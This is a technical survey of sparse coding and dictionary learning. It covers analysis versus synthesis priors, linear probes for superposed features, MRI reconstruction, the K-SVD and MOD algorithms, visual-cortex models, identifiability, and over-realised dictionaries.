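*ℓ¹-Analysis Minimization and Generalized (Co-)Sparsity* (2017) finds that counts like s ln(m/s) predict the number of measurements needed well for mildly redundant systems such as random tight frames, but fall far short of explaining how well L1-analysis performs with highly redundant and coherent ones. Real devices also can't always take fully random mixtures. An MRI scanner, for example, measures Fourier coefficients of the image. *Compressive Sensing with Redundant Dictionaries and Structured Measurements* (2015) proves the D-RIP for measurements that sample the rows of an orthonormal matrix, but these measurements work for every dictionary only if the device first flips the signs of the signal's entries at random. Without the flips, an atom that coincides with an unsampled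 row produces only zero measurements.

### Synthesis and analysis

L1-analysis tests a candidate signal against the atoms, while basis pursuit builds the signal from them. Elad, Milanfar and Rubinstein (2007), in *Analysis versus synthesis in signal priors*, compare the two approaches. The synthesis approach minimises

‖y − ΦDz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

over codes z and returns the signal Dz. The analysis approach minimises

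‖y − Φx‖₂² + λ‖Ωx‖₁

over signals x, where each row of Ω is a pattern to test the signal against. A common choice is Ω = Dᵀ.

If D is a basis and Ω is its inverse, the two approaches give the same answer, because Ωx is then the only code of x. In an overcomplete dictionary, they can rank signals in opposite orders. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) with Ω = Dᵀ, and compare three signals of length 2:

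| Signal | Synthesis penalty | Analysis penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), along the first atom | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| (1.2, 1.6), along the third atom | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| (1.6, −1.2), perpendicular to the third atom | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The synthesis penalty is the smallest L1 norm of any exact code, so it favours the atoms themselves. The analysis penalty favours signals perpendicular to n − 1 independent rows of Ω, where n is the signal dimension, and there can be an enormous number of these signals. For a dictionary of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, Elad and colleagues count 256 signals that synthesis favours most. For analysis, their program easily found 10,000, and the only known upper limit on the total was about 10⁷⁵.

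They then added noise to both kinds of signal and tried to remove it. Each method did well on the signals it favoured. Analysis failed completely on sparse combinations of atoms, and synthesis did much worse than analysis on the 10,000 signals that analysis favoured. Synthesis is more general in principle, since one can turn any L1-analysis problem into a synthesis problem by making each favoured signal an atom, but the resulting dictionary is usually far too large to use.

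Elad and colleagues denoised real 128-by-128-pixel images with a dictionary of small cosine patterns in overlapping blocks. They varied the overlap so that the dictionary had 1, 4, 16 or 64 times as many atoms as pixels. At a ratio of 1, the analysis and synthesis methods are equivalent. Raising the ratio to 4 clearly improved the analysis results, and higher ratios improved them slightly further, but the synthesis results became slightly worse as the ratio grew.

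Elad and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that analysis uses all the atoms at once, so it depends less on any single atom, whereas a wrong atom in a sparse code can lead to more wrong atoms that compensate for it. The other is that a very large synthesis dictionary may be able to describe too many unwanted signals, including noise. Fletcher and colleagues found the same danger in their small denoising simulation. Elad and colleagues call their image results a sample case and don't recommend one approach over the other.

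Synthesis also has more unknowns than analysis. At a ratio of 64, synthesis has to find 1,048,576 weights, while analysis has to find 16,384 pixels at any ratio. *MORESANE* (2014), which presents a method for making images from radio-telescope data, calls this a clear problem for synthesis but reports mixed evidence about quality. One comparison it cites favoured synthesis at low noise and analysis at high noise.

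### When the code itself matters

Researchers who study neural networks usually do want the code. They treat the activations of a layer as a sum of concept atoms, x = Dz, and want to know which concepts are active. Here the network has already reduced a long list of concepts to n activations, and the simplest way to read one back is with a linear probe. This is a fixed vector bᵢ whose inner product with x serves as an estimate of zᵢ:

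⟨bᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, dᵢ⟩ + the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, dⱼ⟩ over all other active atoms.

The second part is interference, where the probe for one atom also responds to another. With no more atoms than dimensions, probes can avoid this even if the atoms overlap. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each respond by 1 to their own atom and by 0 to the other. But if we add (0, 1) to the dictionary, both probes respond to it, by −0.75 and 1.25.

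Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions n linear probes need to estimate every weight to within ε, for every code that uses k of the m atoms with weights between −1 and 1. If each probe is the atom itself and all overlaps between atoms are below ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Random atoms have overlaps that small once n is of order k² ln m. L1 minimisation, which is nonlinear, needs only on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions.

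They also prove that better probes can't remove most of this gap. The matrix of all responses ⟨bᵢ, dⱼ⟩ must be close to 1 on its diagonal, but its rank is at most n. A theorem by Alon implies that if n is too small, any large group of concepts contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. There are then enough such pairs that some probe responds this strongly to 2k other atoms. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input with exactly those k concepts pushes the error above ε. This gives a lower limit on n of order (k²/ln k) ln(m/k). A related result for yes-or-no concepts shows that adding a bias and an activation function to each probe doesn't help much.

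Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active. Ignoring constants, they estimate 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and about 20,000 for linear decoding. They point out that a typical language-model layer, with 4,096 dimensions, falls between the two.

The figure of 20,000 illustrates the scaling but isn't a proven requirement. The lower limit holds only when ε exceeds k^1.5 · √(5/m), which is 2.2 in this example, larger than the weights. For ε = ½, the proof would apply only with at least 20 million concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the result assumes k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of concepts, and that it doesn't apply to decoders with further nonlinear computation.

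The k² also comes from demanding success on every possible code. As with the coherence guarantee, typical codes do better than the worst case because much of the interference cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for any one fixed support, random atoms and linear probes succeed with probability at least 1 − δ when, without noise,

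n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This grows in proportion to k. For ε = ½, which is enough to separate weights of 1 from 0, and a 1% chance of failure, the example needs about 15,300 dimensions. For nonlinear decoding of typical codes, the phase-transition curve that Donoho and Tanner tested gives a threshold of about 1,300 dimensions.

| Decoder | Codes covered | Dimensions | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
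| L1 minimisation | All | 920 | Ignored |
| Linear probes | All | 20,000 | Ignored |
| L1 minimisation | Typical | 1,300 | Included |
| Linear probes | Typical | 15,300 | Included |

So a large gap remains for typical codes, at least with random atoms. By Vompa's formula, 4,096 dimensions are enough for linear probes to read about 26 active concepts out of a million. A linear probe can therefore fail to read a concept even when the activations are a plain sum that includes it.

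### Learned dictionaries beside neural networks in imaging

In medical imaging, where the goal is to recover the image rather than its code, sparse models now compete with neural networks. Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, write that deep learning has become the state of the art for such problems but that concerns about its trustworthiness remain. They compare methods that learn only the penalty on implausible images and keep the known measurement model Φ. Dictionary learning is the synthesis version of this idea. The analysis version learns filters and penalises their responses to the image. The compared methods have about 15,000 to 4 million parameters.

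More parameters can improve accuracy but make reconstruction slower. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports that, on simulated MRI data, a neural network with 67 million parameters gave better images than a model built on learned filters, but took about 129 seconds per image, compared with 2 seconds for the filter-based model. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) cites evidence that learned reconstructions can be unstable, can get worse when the kind of image changes and can contain plausible structures that aren't in the patient. It also warns that comparisons often favour the learned method because nobody has tuned the classical one for each condition.

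Schulz, Schote and colleagues (2026), in *Learning spatially adaptive sparsity level maps for arbitrary convolutional dictionaries*, combine the two approaches. Their dictionary consists of small learned filters that can appear anywhere in the image, so 128 filters give roughly 128 atoms per pixel. A neural network sets how strongly to penalise each filter at each position, and FISTA then computes the code. The researchers compared their method with three neural networks on simulated scans from low-field MRI machines, which produce noisy, low-resolution images. All the methods were trained on brain scans. On new brain scans, all three networks were more accurate than their method. On knee scans, which were not in the training data, the gap narrowed noticeably. The researchers attribute this to their method relying less on training data.

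The design also lets a user swap in another dictionary after training. On the simulated brain scans, dictionaries of different sizes gave comparable errors. On one real brain scan, a dictionary of 128 filters gave a sharper image than one of 16. But the larger dictionary also had bigger filters (11 by 11 pixels instead of 9 by 9), and there was no reference image to show whether the extra sharpness was accurate.

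## How a dictionary is learned from data

Dictionary learning turns the search for atoms and codes into a single optimisation problem over all the training signals x₁, …, x_N.

### The joint objective

A common version of the problem, which Mairal and colleagues use, is to minimise

½‖x₁ − Dz₁‖₂² + λ‖z₁‖₁ + … + ½‖x_N − Dz_N‖₂² + λ‖z_N‖₁

over the dictionary D and all N codes, with every atom at most one unit long. For each signal, this is the same sum of squared error and L1 penalty that ISTA minimises, except that D can now change too.

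Without the limit on length, the penalty would have no effect. Making every atom ten times longer and every weight ten times smaller leaves Dz unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth, and this can be repeated forever. Limiting only the total length of all the atoms isn't enough. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, point out that some atoms then end up shorter than others. Shorter atoms need larger weights, which increase the penalty, so the codes tend to use them less.

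Mairal and colleagues allow atoms to be shorter than length one because this makes the set of permitted dictionaries convex. Requiring a length of exactly one would not, since the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length one but their average has length 0.71. In the final solution, every atom in use has length one anyway, because stretching a shorter atom and shrinking its weights would lower the penalty.

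Finding the codes is a convex problem when D is fixed, and finding D is convex when the codes are fixed, because the error is a quadratic function of the atoms. But the problem is not convex in both together. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions can't be worse than both of them, and here it can be. If the signal is the number 1, with one atom d and one weight z that are also numbers, and λ = 0.1, then the pairs d = 1, z = 1 and d = −1, z = −1 both fit exactly and have an objective of 0.1. Their average is d = 0, z = 0, which doesn't fit at all and has an objective of 0.5.

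Dictionary learning usually alternates between two steps. The first finds codes for the current dictionary, using any inference method for a known dictionary, and the second improves the dictionary for those codes. The main algorithms differ mostly in the second step.

### Olshausen and Field's gradient step

Olshausen and Field used squared error plus a sparsity cost on each weight. They tried the absolute value, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²) as the cost, and found qualitatively similar results with all three. For each image patch, their algorithm adjusts the weights until the objective almost stops falling. It then moves each atom a small distance:

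dⱼ ← dⱼ + η · average of zⱼ(x − Dz).

The average is over a batch of patches, 100 in their main experiment. Each atom therefore moves towards whatever is still missing from the reconstructions of the patches that use it, and patches that use it heavily count for more. To control the atoms' lengths, the algorithm slowly rescales each atom so that all the weights keep the same variance.

Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images made from known sparse components: single pixels, gratings and overlapping Gabor functions. The method started from random atoms and recovered the components in all three cases.

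### Lewicki and Sejnowski's probabilistic version

Lewicki and Sejnowski start from a different goal, which is to find the dictionary that makes the observed signals most probable. A dictionary can produce a signal through many codes, so the probability of the signal adds up over all of them:

P(x | D) = ∫ P(z) P(x | D, z) dz.

Olshausen and Field's method in effect replaces this integral with the value of the integrand at the single best code. Lewicki and Sejnowski report that this approximation tends to break down when noise is low or the dictionary is highly overcomplete. They also account for how quickly the probability falls off around the best code, because a broad peak contains more total probability than a narrow one of the same height. They approximate the peak by a Gaussian, whose integral has a formula.

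With the Laplacian prior, whose strength is θ, and some simplifications that suit low noise, their rule becomes

D ← D + ηD(θ · sign(z)zᵀ − I),

averaged over signals, where sign(z) replaces each weight by 1, −1 or 0. The squared error no longer appears, because the best code readjusts to each small change in the dictionary and keeps the fit. The term −I shrinks every atom, since longer atoms make the peak narrower. The other term lengthens an atom according to how much the codes use it. These two effects balance when the average size of a weight is 1/θ, exactly its average under the prior, so the rule needs no separate limit on length.

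In two dimensions, the method found the directions of three or four true atoms, typically in fewer than 20 iterations, but estimated their lengths less precisely. Lewicki and Sejnowski also trained a dictionary of 128 atoms on 64-sample stretches of speech from one speaker. By their estimate, coding the speech took 2.19 bits per sample with the learned dictionary, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. Unlike pure sinusoids, many of the learned atoms had several peaks in their frequency spectrum or covered a broad band.

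Aharon and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian approximation may be too limited to describe the true distribution of codes.

### The method of optimal directions and K-SVD

A gradient step only moves the dictionary part of the way towards the best one for the current codes. Engan and colleagues' method of optimal directions (MOD) goes there at once. If the columns of X are the signals and the columns of Z are their codes, the dictionary with the smallest squared error is

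D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.

The method then rescales the atoms to length one. Aharon and colleagues show that repeating Olshausen and Field's gradient step with the codes held fixed would eventually lead to the same dictionary. MOD has to invert an m-by-m matrix, which they call nearly impractical for very large dictionaries.

Their own algorithm, K-SVD, updates one atom at a time and lets that atom's weights change along with it. It assumes a fixed maximum number of atoms per signal and starts each round by computing codes with a method such as orthogonal matching pursuit. For each atom dⱼ, it then takes these steps:

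1. Select the signals whose codes use dⱼ.
2. Subtract from each of them everything that the other atoms contribute.
3. Find the single direction, and one weight per selected signal, that together best reproduce what is left.
4. Make that direction the new atom and those weights its new weights.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves the third step exactly by finding the closest approximation to a table of numbers in which every column is a multiple of one vector. Without the first step, nearly every signal would get a nonzero weight for the atom, and the codes would stop being sparse. The updates never add an atom to a code, so the algorithm has to recompute the codes in every round to improve on the initial choice of supports.

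An example with one atom shows how the three updates differ. The signals are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the current atom is (1, 0). The best weights are then 2 and 1, and both residuals are (0, 1). The gradient step adds η(2 · (0, 1) + 1 · (0, 1)) = η(0, 3) to the atom. The table shows each method's atom after scaling to length one, with the weights scaled to match for the first two methods.

| Update | New atom | Total squared error |
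|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 2.00 |
| Gradient step, η = 0.1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 0.65 |
| MOD | (0.86, 0.51) | 0.20 |
| K-SVD | (0.85, 0.53) | 0.15 |

MOD gives the best atom for weights in the ratio 2 to 1. K-SVD does slightly better because it also changes that ratio, to about 1.6 to 1.

With several atoms, the order of the updates matters too, since K-SVD uses the new weights of one atom when it updates the next. When Aharon and colleagues instead updated all the atoms in parallel from the old weights, they got worse solutions and typically needed more than four times as many iterations.

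If K-SVD always found the best code for each signal, no step could increase the error. Greedy methods can return a worse code than the previous round's, but the algorithm can then keep the old one. Even so, K-SVD can get stuck in a local minimum. To make this less likely, Aharon and colleagues replace each atom that few signals use, and one of any two nearly identical atoms, with the training signal that the dictionary currently represents worst.

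One test of K-SVD used 1,500 signals of 20 numbers each. Each signal was a mixture of 3 atoms from a random dictionary of 50, with or without added noise. An atom counted as found if the absolute value of its inner product with some learned atom was above 0.99, which means an angle of less than about 8 degrees, ignoring sign. K-SVD found more of the true atoms than an earlier method that places a prior on the dictionary. The gap narrowed when the dictionary had only 30 atoms and training ran for longer.

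### Learning from one signal at a time

All these updates become expensive if they go through millions of signals every time. Mairal and colleagues' online algorithm takes one signal, computes its code with the current dictionary, and improves the dictionary straight away. It summarises all the past signals in two tables, which it updates after each new one:

A ← A + zzᵀ and B ← B + xzᵀ.

If all the codes stayed fixed, A and B would be the ZZᵀ and XZᵀ of MOD. The online algorithm avoids inverting A by improving one atom at a time. With aⱼ and bⱼ for the j-th columns of the tables, it computes

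u = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ

and makes u the new atom, after shrinking it to length one if it is longer. There is no step size to tune, and the memory required doesn't grow with the number of signals. For 200 atoms and patches of 100 pixels, the tables contain 60,000 numbers, whereas 100,000 stored patches would take 10 million.

The algorithm never recomputes old codes, so the tables contain codes that were best for earlier dictionaries. The error computed from them is therefore an upper bound on the true objective for the signals seen so far. Mairal and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero as training continues, under assumptions that include a unique code for each signal. Giving recent codes more weight speeds up training on large collections. Solving the problem very precisely for the training signals would be wasted effort, because they are only a sample of the signals the dictionary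 has to represent.

The same proof shows that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective to first order. Mairal and colleagues note that no published algorithm, including theirs, is guaranteed to find the global optimum, but that stationary points are often good enough in applications such as image restoration.

### What natural images produce

Olshausen and Field trained their main dictionary on patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the atoms had become patterns of light and dark stripes. They were localised (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented at a particular angle, and band-pass (sensitive to detail in a limited range of sizes).

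The receptive fields of simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), have these three properties. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual scene that affects its response, together with the pattern of light that excites or inhibits it. Earlier attempts to derive such fields from image statistics had not produced a full set with all three properties. Principal component analysis, for example, finds perpendicular patterns that account for the most variance, but they spread across the whole image patch. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which Olshausen and Field argue can't capture lines and edges.

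The match with simple cells was close but not exact. Each atom covered a frequency range of 1.1 octaves on average (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The atoms were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. Olshausen and Field also didn't account for other properties of simple cells, such as the way some respond only to movement in one direction.

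A cell's response corresponds to an atom's weight, which also depends on the other atoms, so the comparison of cells with atoms is not quite direct. Olshausen and Field therefore showed their trained model a spot of light at each position and recorded the weights. The receptive fields they measured looked very similar to the atoms. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* argues that competition between overlapping atoms could explain why simple cells deviate slightly from a linear response.

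That model had fewer atoms than pixels. More overcomplete dictionaries contain a greater variety of atoms. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) found that blobs of several sizes, ridge-like patterns and gratings appear when either overcompleteness or sparsity increases. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) reports new types of atom as the overcompleteness ratio approaches 10. For the same accuracy, the codes had a smaller L1 norm and their weights fell off more steeply from largest to smallest, but denoising improved only modestly.

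The types of atom also depend on the data. Dodds and DeWeese (2019) trained highly overcomplete models on images and speech in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*. For images, the weights had similar, roughly Laplacian distributions across all types of atom. For speech, the distributions varied widely between types, so a single Laplacian prior for all atoms suits images better than speech.

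### Sparse coding as a model of the visual cortex

Saffari Azar's lecture slides, *Sparse and Overcomplete Representation*, give the number of output fibres per input fibre in V1 as 25 in cats and about 50 in macaques. These figures are only rough indications, because the slides cite no measurements for them. They also aren't estimates of m/n as used here. Signals on different input fibres may overlap, making the number of input dimensions smaller than the number of fibres, and not every output has to represent the weight of an atom.

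The main objection to sparse coding as a model of V1 comes from recordings during development. If the cortex learns to represent images sparsely, its activity should become sparser with experience. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No Evidence for Active Sparsification in the Visual Cortex*, examined responses to natural films in ferrets of different ages. Sparseness fell with visual experience, both when measured by how few neurons respond at a given moment and when measured by how rarely each neuron responds over time. They concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness.

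Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that some sparse coding models also become less sparse as they learn. The objective rewards accuracy as well as sparsity, so a model that begins with few active units and a poor fit can improve by using more units. With soft thresholding, for example, an atom stays inactive unless its overlap with the residual exceeds λ. Random atoms may rarely reach that level, while trained atoms that resemble parts of the image reach it more often.

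Other models become sparser during training. In Olshausen and Field's model, the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when most are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20. The ferret data therefore count against models that become sparser, but not against sparse coding in general. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because either an increase or a decrease in sparseness during development is compatible with some version of it.

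Experience can make real neurons' responses sparser too. *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that responses became sparser as animals saw the same set of images over several days. Neurons with low or moderate activity responded less, while highly active ones kept similar responses. This doesn't contradict the finding about early development, which is a different situation.

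*V1 and information coding* raises a separate objection, that an area with as many outputs as V1 is unlikely to exist to compress images further. According to the chapter, most of the redundancy in images lies in pairwise correlations, and the retina has already removed much of it. This is a stronger argument against efficiency as the purpose of V1 than against sparse coding itself, since an overcomplete code may help in finding objects even if it provides no compression.

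### When the data determine the dictionary

A learned dictionary can match receptive fields or reproduce signals well without containing the atoms that generated the data. Those atoms are identifiable only if every dictionary that explains the data equally well contains the same atoms, up to order and sign. These two ambiguities are unavoidable because Dz stays the same when the atoms are reordered along with their weights, or when an atom and its weight both change sign.

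Atoms that always occur together fail this test. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every signal contains either both of the first two or neither. The table compares these two with their normalised sum and difference, (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0).

| Signal | True weights | L1 | Weights of sum and difference | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 1, 2 | 3.00 | 2.12, −0.71 | 2.83 |
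| (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1 | 3.00 | 2.12, 0.71 | 2.83 |
| (3, 2, 0) | 3, 2 | 5.00 | 3.54, 0.71 | 4.24 |

Both pairs of atoms fit every signal exactly, as would any two independent vectors in the same plane, so the data determine the plane but not the atoms. The L1 penalty is lower for the wrong pair here because the true weights rise and fall together, and the sum of the true atoms captures most of both. If the two weights were always equal, the sum alone would fit every signal, and even a penalty on the number of atoms used would favour the wrong answer.

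Signals with other supports would help, but more signals of the same kind wouldn't. For example, (1, 0, 1) contains the first and third atoms. Representing it with the sum and difference also requires the third atom, which exceeds a limit of two atoms per signal. Enough signals of this type determine a second plane, which meets the original plane along the direction of the first atom. The second atom can still be any other direction in the original plane until the data include signals that contain it without the first.

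Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that the dictionary is unique if the codes are sparse enough and the signals are numerous and varied enough. Their conditions include a spark above 2k, so that each k-atom code is unique, and at least k + 1 signals for each possible support of size k. Signals that share a support must span k dimensions, and signals with different supports must not be linearly dependent by coincidence. The proof also places similar requirements on any competing dictionary and its codes, and nobody can check those requirements in advance.

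Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed all requirements on the competing dictionary except that it has the same number of atoms and uses at most k per signal. Their proof follows the pattern of the two planes. They include enough signals for each true support that at least k of them must share a support in any competing dictionary. Those k signals span the same k-dimensional flat set in both dictionaries, so the two dictionaries have the same flat sets. The intersections of these sets then determine the individual atoms.

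This version needs k · (m choose k)² signals but works with one prepared list of codes for every dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k. If the dictionary is fixed first and the weights are random, (k + 1) · (m choose k) signals are enough with probability 1. These numbers are very large:

| Atoms | k | Possible supports | Signals for random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| 4,096 | 10 | 4 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |

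These numbers of signals are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The K-SVD test used the dimensions in the first row, and its 1,500 signals could cover at most 8% of the supports. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments suggest much less data can be enough. They also note that dictionary learning often succeeds with some noise, a case their theorems don't cover.

Hillar and Sommer's result also applies to signals compressed with an unknown matrix Φ. If ΦD satisfies the spark condition, learning from the compressed signals recovers the codes and the atoms of ΦD. In an example they describe, a random matrix halved the number of dimensions of 16-by-16-pixel patches. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating their weights with the original patches revealed the familiar striped patterns, so a dictionary that looks meaningless can still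 give the right codes. They suggest that one brain region could recover another's sparse activity in this way, even if few fibres connect them.

Even when the dictionary is unique, an algorithm may not find it. If the theorem's conditions hold, an algorithm that reproduces every signal with at most k atoms each must have found the true atoms, but it may get stuck before that. Schnass, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, therefore studies when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the criterion that K-SVD minimises. The analysis assumes that the true dictionary is a tight frame and that the weights are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution. Even when the true dictionary is a local minimum, an algorithm has to start close enough to reach it.

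## Whether extra atoms make learning easier

A dictionary-learning algorithm can fail to find the true atoms even when the data determine them, because it can get stuck in a local minimum. One remedy is to learn an over-realised dictionary, which has more atoms than the true one, and discard the extra atoms afterwards.

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data have dimensions, and a learned dictionary is over-realised if it has more atoms than the true one. Suppose the true dictionary has m = 70 atoms in n = 50 dimensions, so it is overcomplete with a ratio of 1.4. A learned dictionary with 70 atoms is not over-realised, but one with m′ = 100 atoms is, because it has 30 more than the true dictionary. Raising m changes the data, while raising m′ changes only the model fitted to them.

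### Learning more atoms than the truth contains

Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, tested the remedy with these dimensions. They drew 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions and made 300 training signals, each a noiseless mixture of three atoms with random weights. They then used the online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues to learn dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms, with orthogonal matching pursuit for the codes. They ran the experiment 20 times and measured the error on 1,000 new signals.

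To compare dictionaries of different sizes, they look up the nearest learned atom for each true atom:

distance = average over the true atoms dᵢ of the smallest ‖dᵢ ± d̂ⱼ‖₂² among the learned atoms d̂ⱼ.

The distance is zero when the learned dictionary contains an exact copy of every true atom, up to sign, even if it also contains other atoms. For atoms of length one, the squared distance between two atoms is 2 − 2|⟨dᵢ, d̂ⱼ⟩|, so an inner product of 0.99, the threshold in the K-SVD test, corresponds to a squared distance of 0.02.

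As the learned dictionary grew beyond 70 atoms, the error on new signals and the distance to the true atoms both fell over some range. Extra atoms helped even though a 70-atom dictionary with no error exists, so the algorithm evidently failed to find it when limited to 70. With still more atoms, the training signals continued to fit perfectly, but the error on new signals rose. A dictionary of 300 or more atoms can store every training signal as an atom, so a perfect fit no longer requires the true atoms. The range over which extra atoms helped depended on the number of training signals.

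A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain an atom near each true atom by chance, but this effect is small here. By a rough calculation, 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions are at a distance of about 1.3 from the true atoms, and 500 random atoms are still at about 1.1.

To compare dictionaries of equal size, Sulam and colleagues also pruned the larger ones to 70 atoms. After training a dictionary of 100 atoms on 500 signals, they found that each learned atom was either very close to a true atom or clearly far from all of them. The close ones also appeared in many more of the signals' codes, so they kept the 70 atoms used most often. Pruning made some mistakes, but the 70 atoms it kept were still considerably closer to the true atoms than 70 atoms learned directly.

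The rule requires knowing m, which is unknown for real data. Sulam and colleagues noticed that the usage of the least-used atom drops sharply as soon as the learned dictionary has more atoms than the true one, and they suggest using this drop to estimate m.

A coherence condition guarantees that the atom that best matches a signal is always one of the close ones. Like other coherence conditions, it is stricter than necessary. Random dictionaries of this size have a coherence of about 0.49. At that level, the condition covers only signals made of one atom, but the rule worked with three.

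The gain appeared across a range of dimensions, sparsity levels and dictionary sizes. It was smaller with an L1 penalty or K-SVD, and it shrank steadily as noise increased.

Buhai, Halpern and colleagues had earlier found the same effect with a much simpler learner, in *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models* (2019). Their learner computed codes with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, then took a gradient step on the dictionary. The true dictionary had 24 atoms in 12 pairs, and the two atoms of each pair were only 5 or 10 degrees apart. They ran each setting 500 times from random starts.

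| Angle within pairs | Learned atoms | True atoms found, of 24 | Runs that found all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 | 19.8 | 17.2% |
| 10° | 48 | 23.8 | 88.4% |
| 5° | 24 | 8.7 | 0% |
| 5° | 48 | 14.5 | 1.4% |

Surplus atoms helped at both angles, but they didn't solve the harder problem, where even the larger dictionary almost never found every atom.

Buhai and colleagues experimented mostly with noisy-OR networks, in which hidden yes-or-no causes switch on observed yes-or-no features. On one dataset with 8 true causes, models that learned 8 causes recovered all the true ones in 30% of runs. The success rate was 74% with 16 learned causes and 76% with 128. In successful runs, the surplus causes were nearly always either unused or near-copies of correct ones, so a simple filter could remove them.

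### More starting guesses or an easier search

A learner with the right number of atoms can get stuck. Suppose the true atoms are a = (0.8, 0.6, 0), b = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), every signal is one of them, and each code may use only one atom. A learner with three atoms can end up with one atom at (1, 0, 0), halfway between a and b, and two copies of c.

The halfway atom overlaps a and b by 0.8 each, which leaves a squared error of 0.36 for each. Turning it towards a would add more error for b than it removed for a. Moving the spare copy of c slightly doesn't help either, because it would represent a or b better than the halfway atom only if it overlapped one of them by more than 0.8. So no small change improves the dictionary, even though a perfect dictionary exists.

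A fourth atom with a random starting direction has a 40% chance of overlapping either a or b by more than 0.8. If it does, it takes over that signal and moves onto it, and the halfway atom can then move onto the other. Pruning removes the extra copy of c.

In this example, the extra atom helps because it is one more starting guess. Buhai and colleagues trace this idea to Dasgupta and Schulman's work on clustering, where the learner must find the centres of several groups of points. If the learner uses data points as starting guesses, it needs at least one from every group. With 70 equally common groups, that takes about 338 random draws on average, so 70 starting guesses will almost certainly miss some groups.

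The idea works less well for dictionaries. A signal that mixes several atoms is not close to any one of them, and random directions are even further away. In 50 dimensions, a random direction overlaps a given atom by more than 0.5 about once in 5,000 tries, and by more than 0.9 less than once in 10¹⁸.

The table above allows a rough test of whether extra atoms help simply by providing more starting guesses, since two separate runs with 24 atoms have as many guesses as one run with 48. If all true atoms are equally easy to find, pooling two 24-atom runs would find about 23.3 true atoms at 10 degrees and 14.3 at 5 degrees. The single 48-atom run found 14.5 at 5 degrees, which is hardly better. At 10 degrees, it missed an average of 0.16 true atoms, while the pooled runs would miss about 0.75. Extra guesses could therefore explain most of the gain in the average number of atoms found, but the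 interaction of all 48 atoms in one run seems to add something at 10 degrees.

Sulam and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They reset the atoms that had survived pruning to their starting values and trained them again without the others. These atoms did worse than when trained with the full set, so good starting positions can't be all that mattered. The discarded atoms must have contributed something during training.

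It is less clear what the extra atoms contributed. Buhai and colleagues tracked one successful run on a noisy-OR network, comparing the learned causes with the true ones at regular intervals. Early in training, several learned causes often competed to match the same true one, and it was hard to predict which would succeed. Later, two learned causes each represented a different part of one diamond-shaped pattern, and it took another 20 passes through the data for one of them to represent the whole pattern. A learner with no extra atoms can't use two for one pattern without leaving another pattern with none.

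These observations suggest that extra atoms make the objective easier to optimise by opening routes out of what would otherwise be local minima. Sulam and colleagues think the sudden drop in usage beyond 70 atoms may reflect such a change, but neither study proves that the local minima disappear.

### When surplus atoms fit the wrong thing

Sulam and colleagues also offer a theoretical account of when larger dictionaries should help. For N training signals, their theorem states that with high probability

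(k/4) · distance ≤ E₁ − ζ(k − 1) + C√(n · m′ · log N / N).

E₁ is the training error, the average of half the squared residual, when each signal may use only one learned atom. The factor ζ, which lies between 0 and 1, corrects for the inability of one atom to fit a mixture of k. The last term bounds the difference between the error on the training signals and the error on new ones. It grows with the number of values the learner has to estimate, n · m′, and shrinks as training signals are added. C is a constant.

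In the formula, a larger dictionary can reduce E₁, but it increases the last term unless the number of signals grows too. The formula doesn't predict the best dictionary size. If C is 1, the last term is 8.2 for 70 atoms and 300 signals, while the left-hand side can't exceed 1.5 when k = 3.

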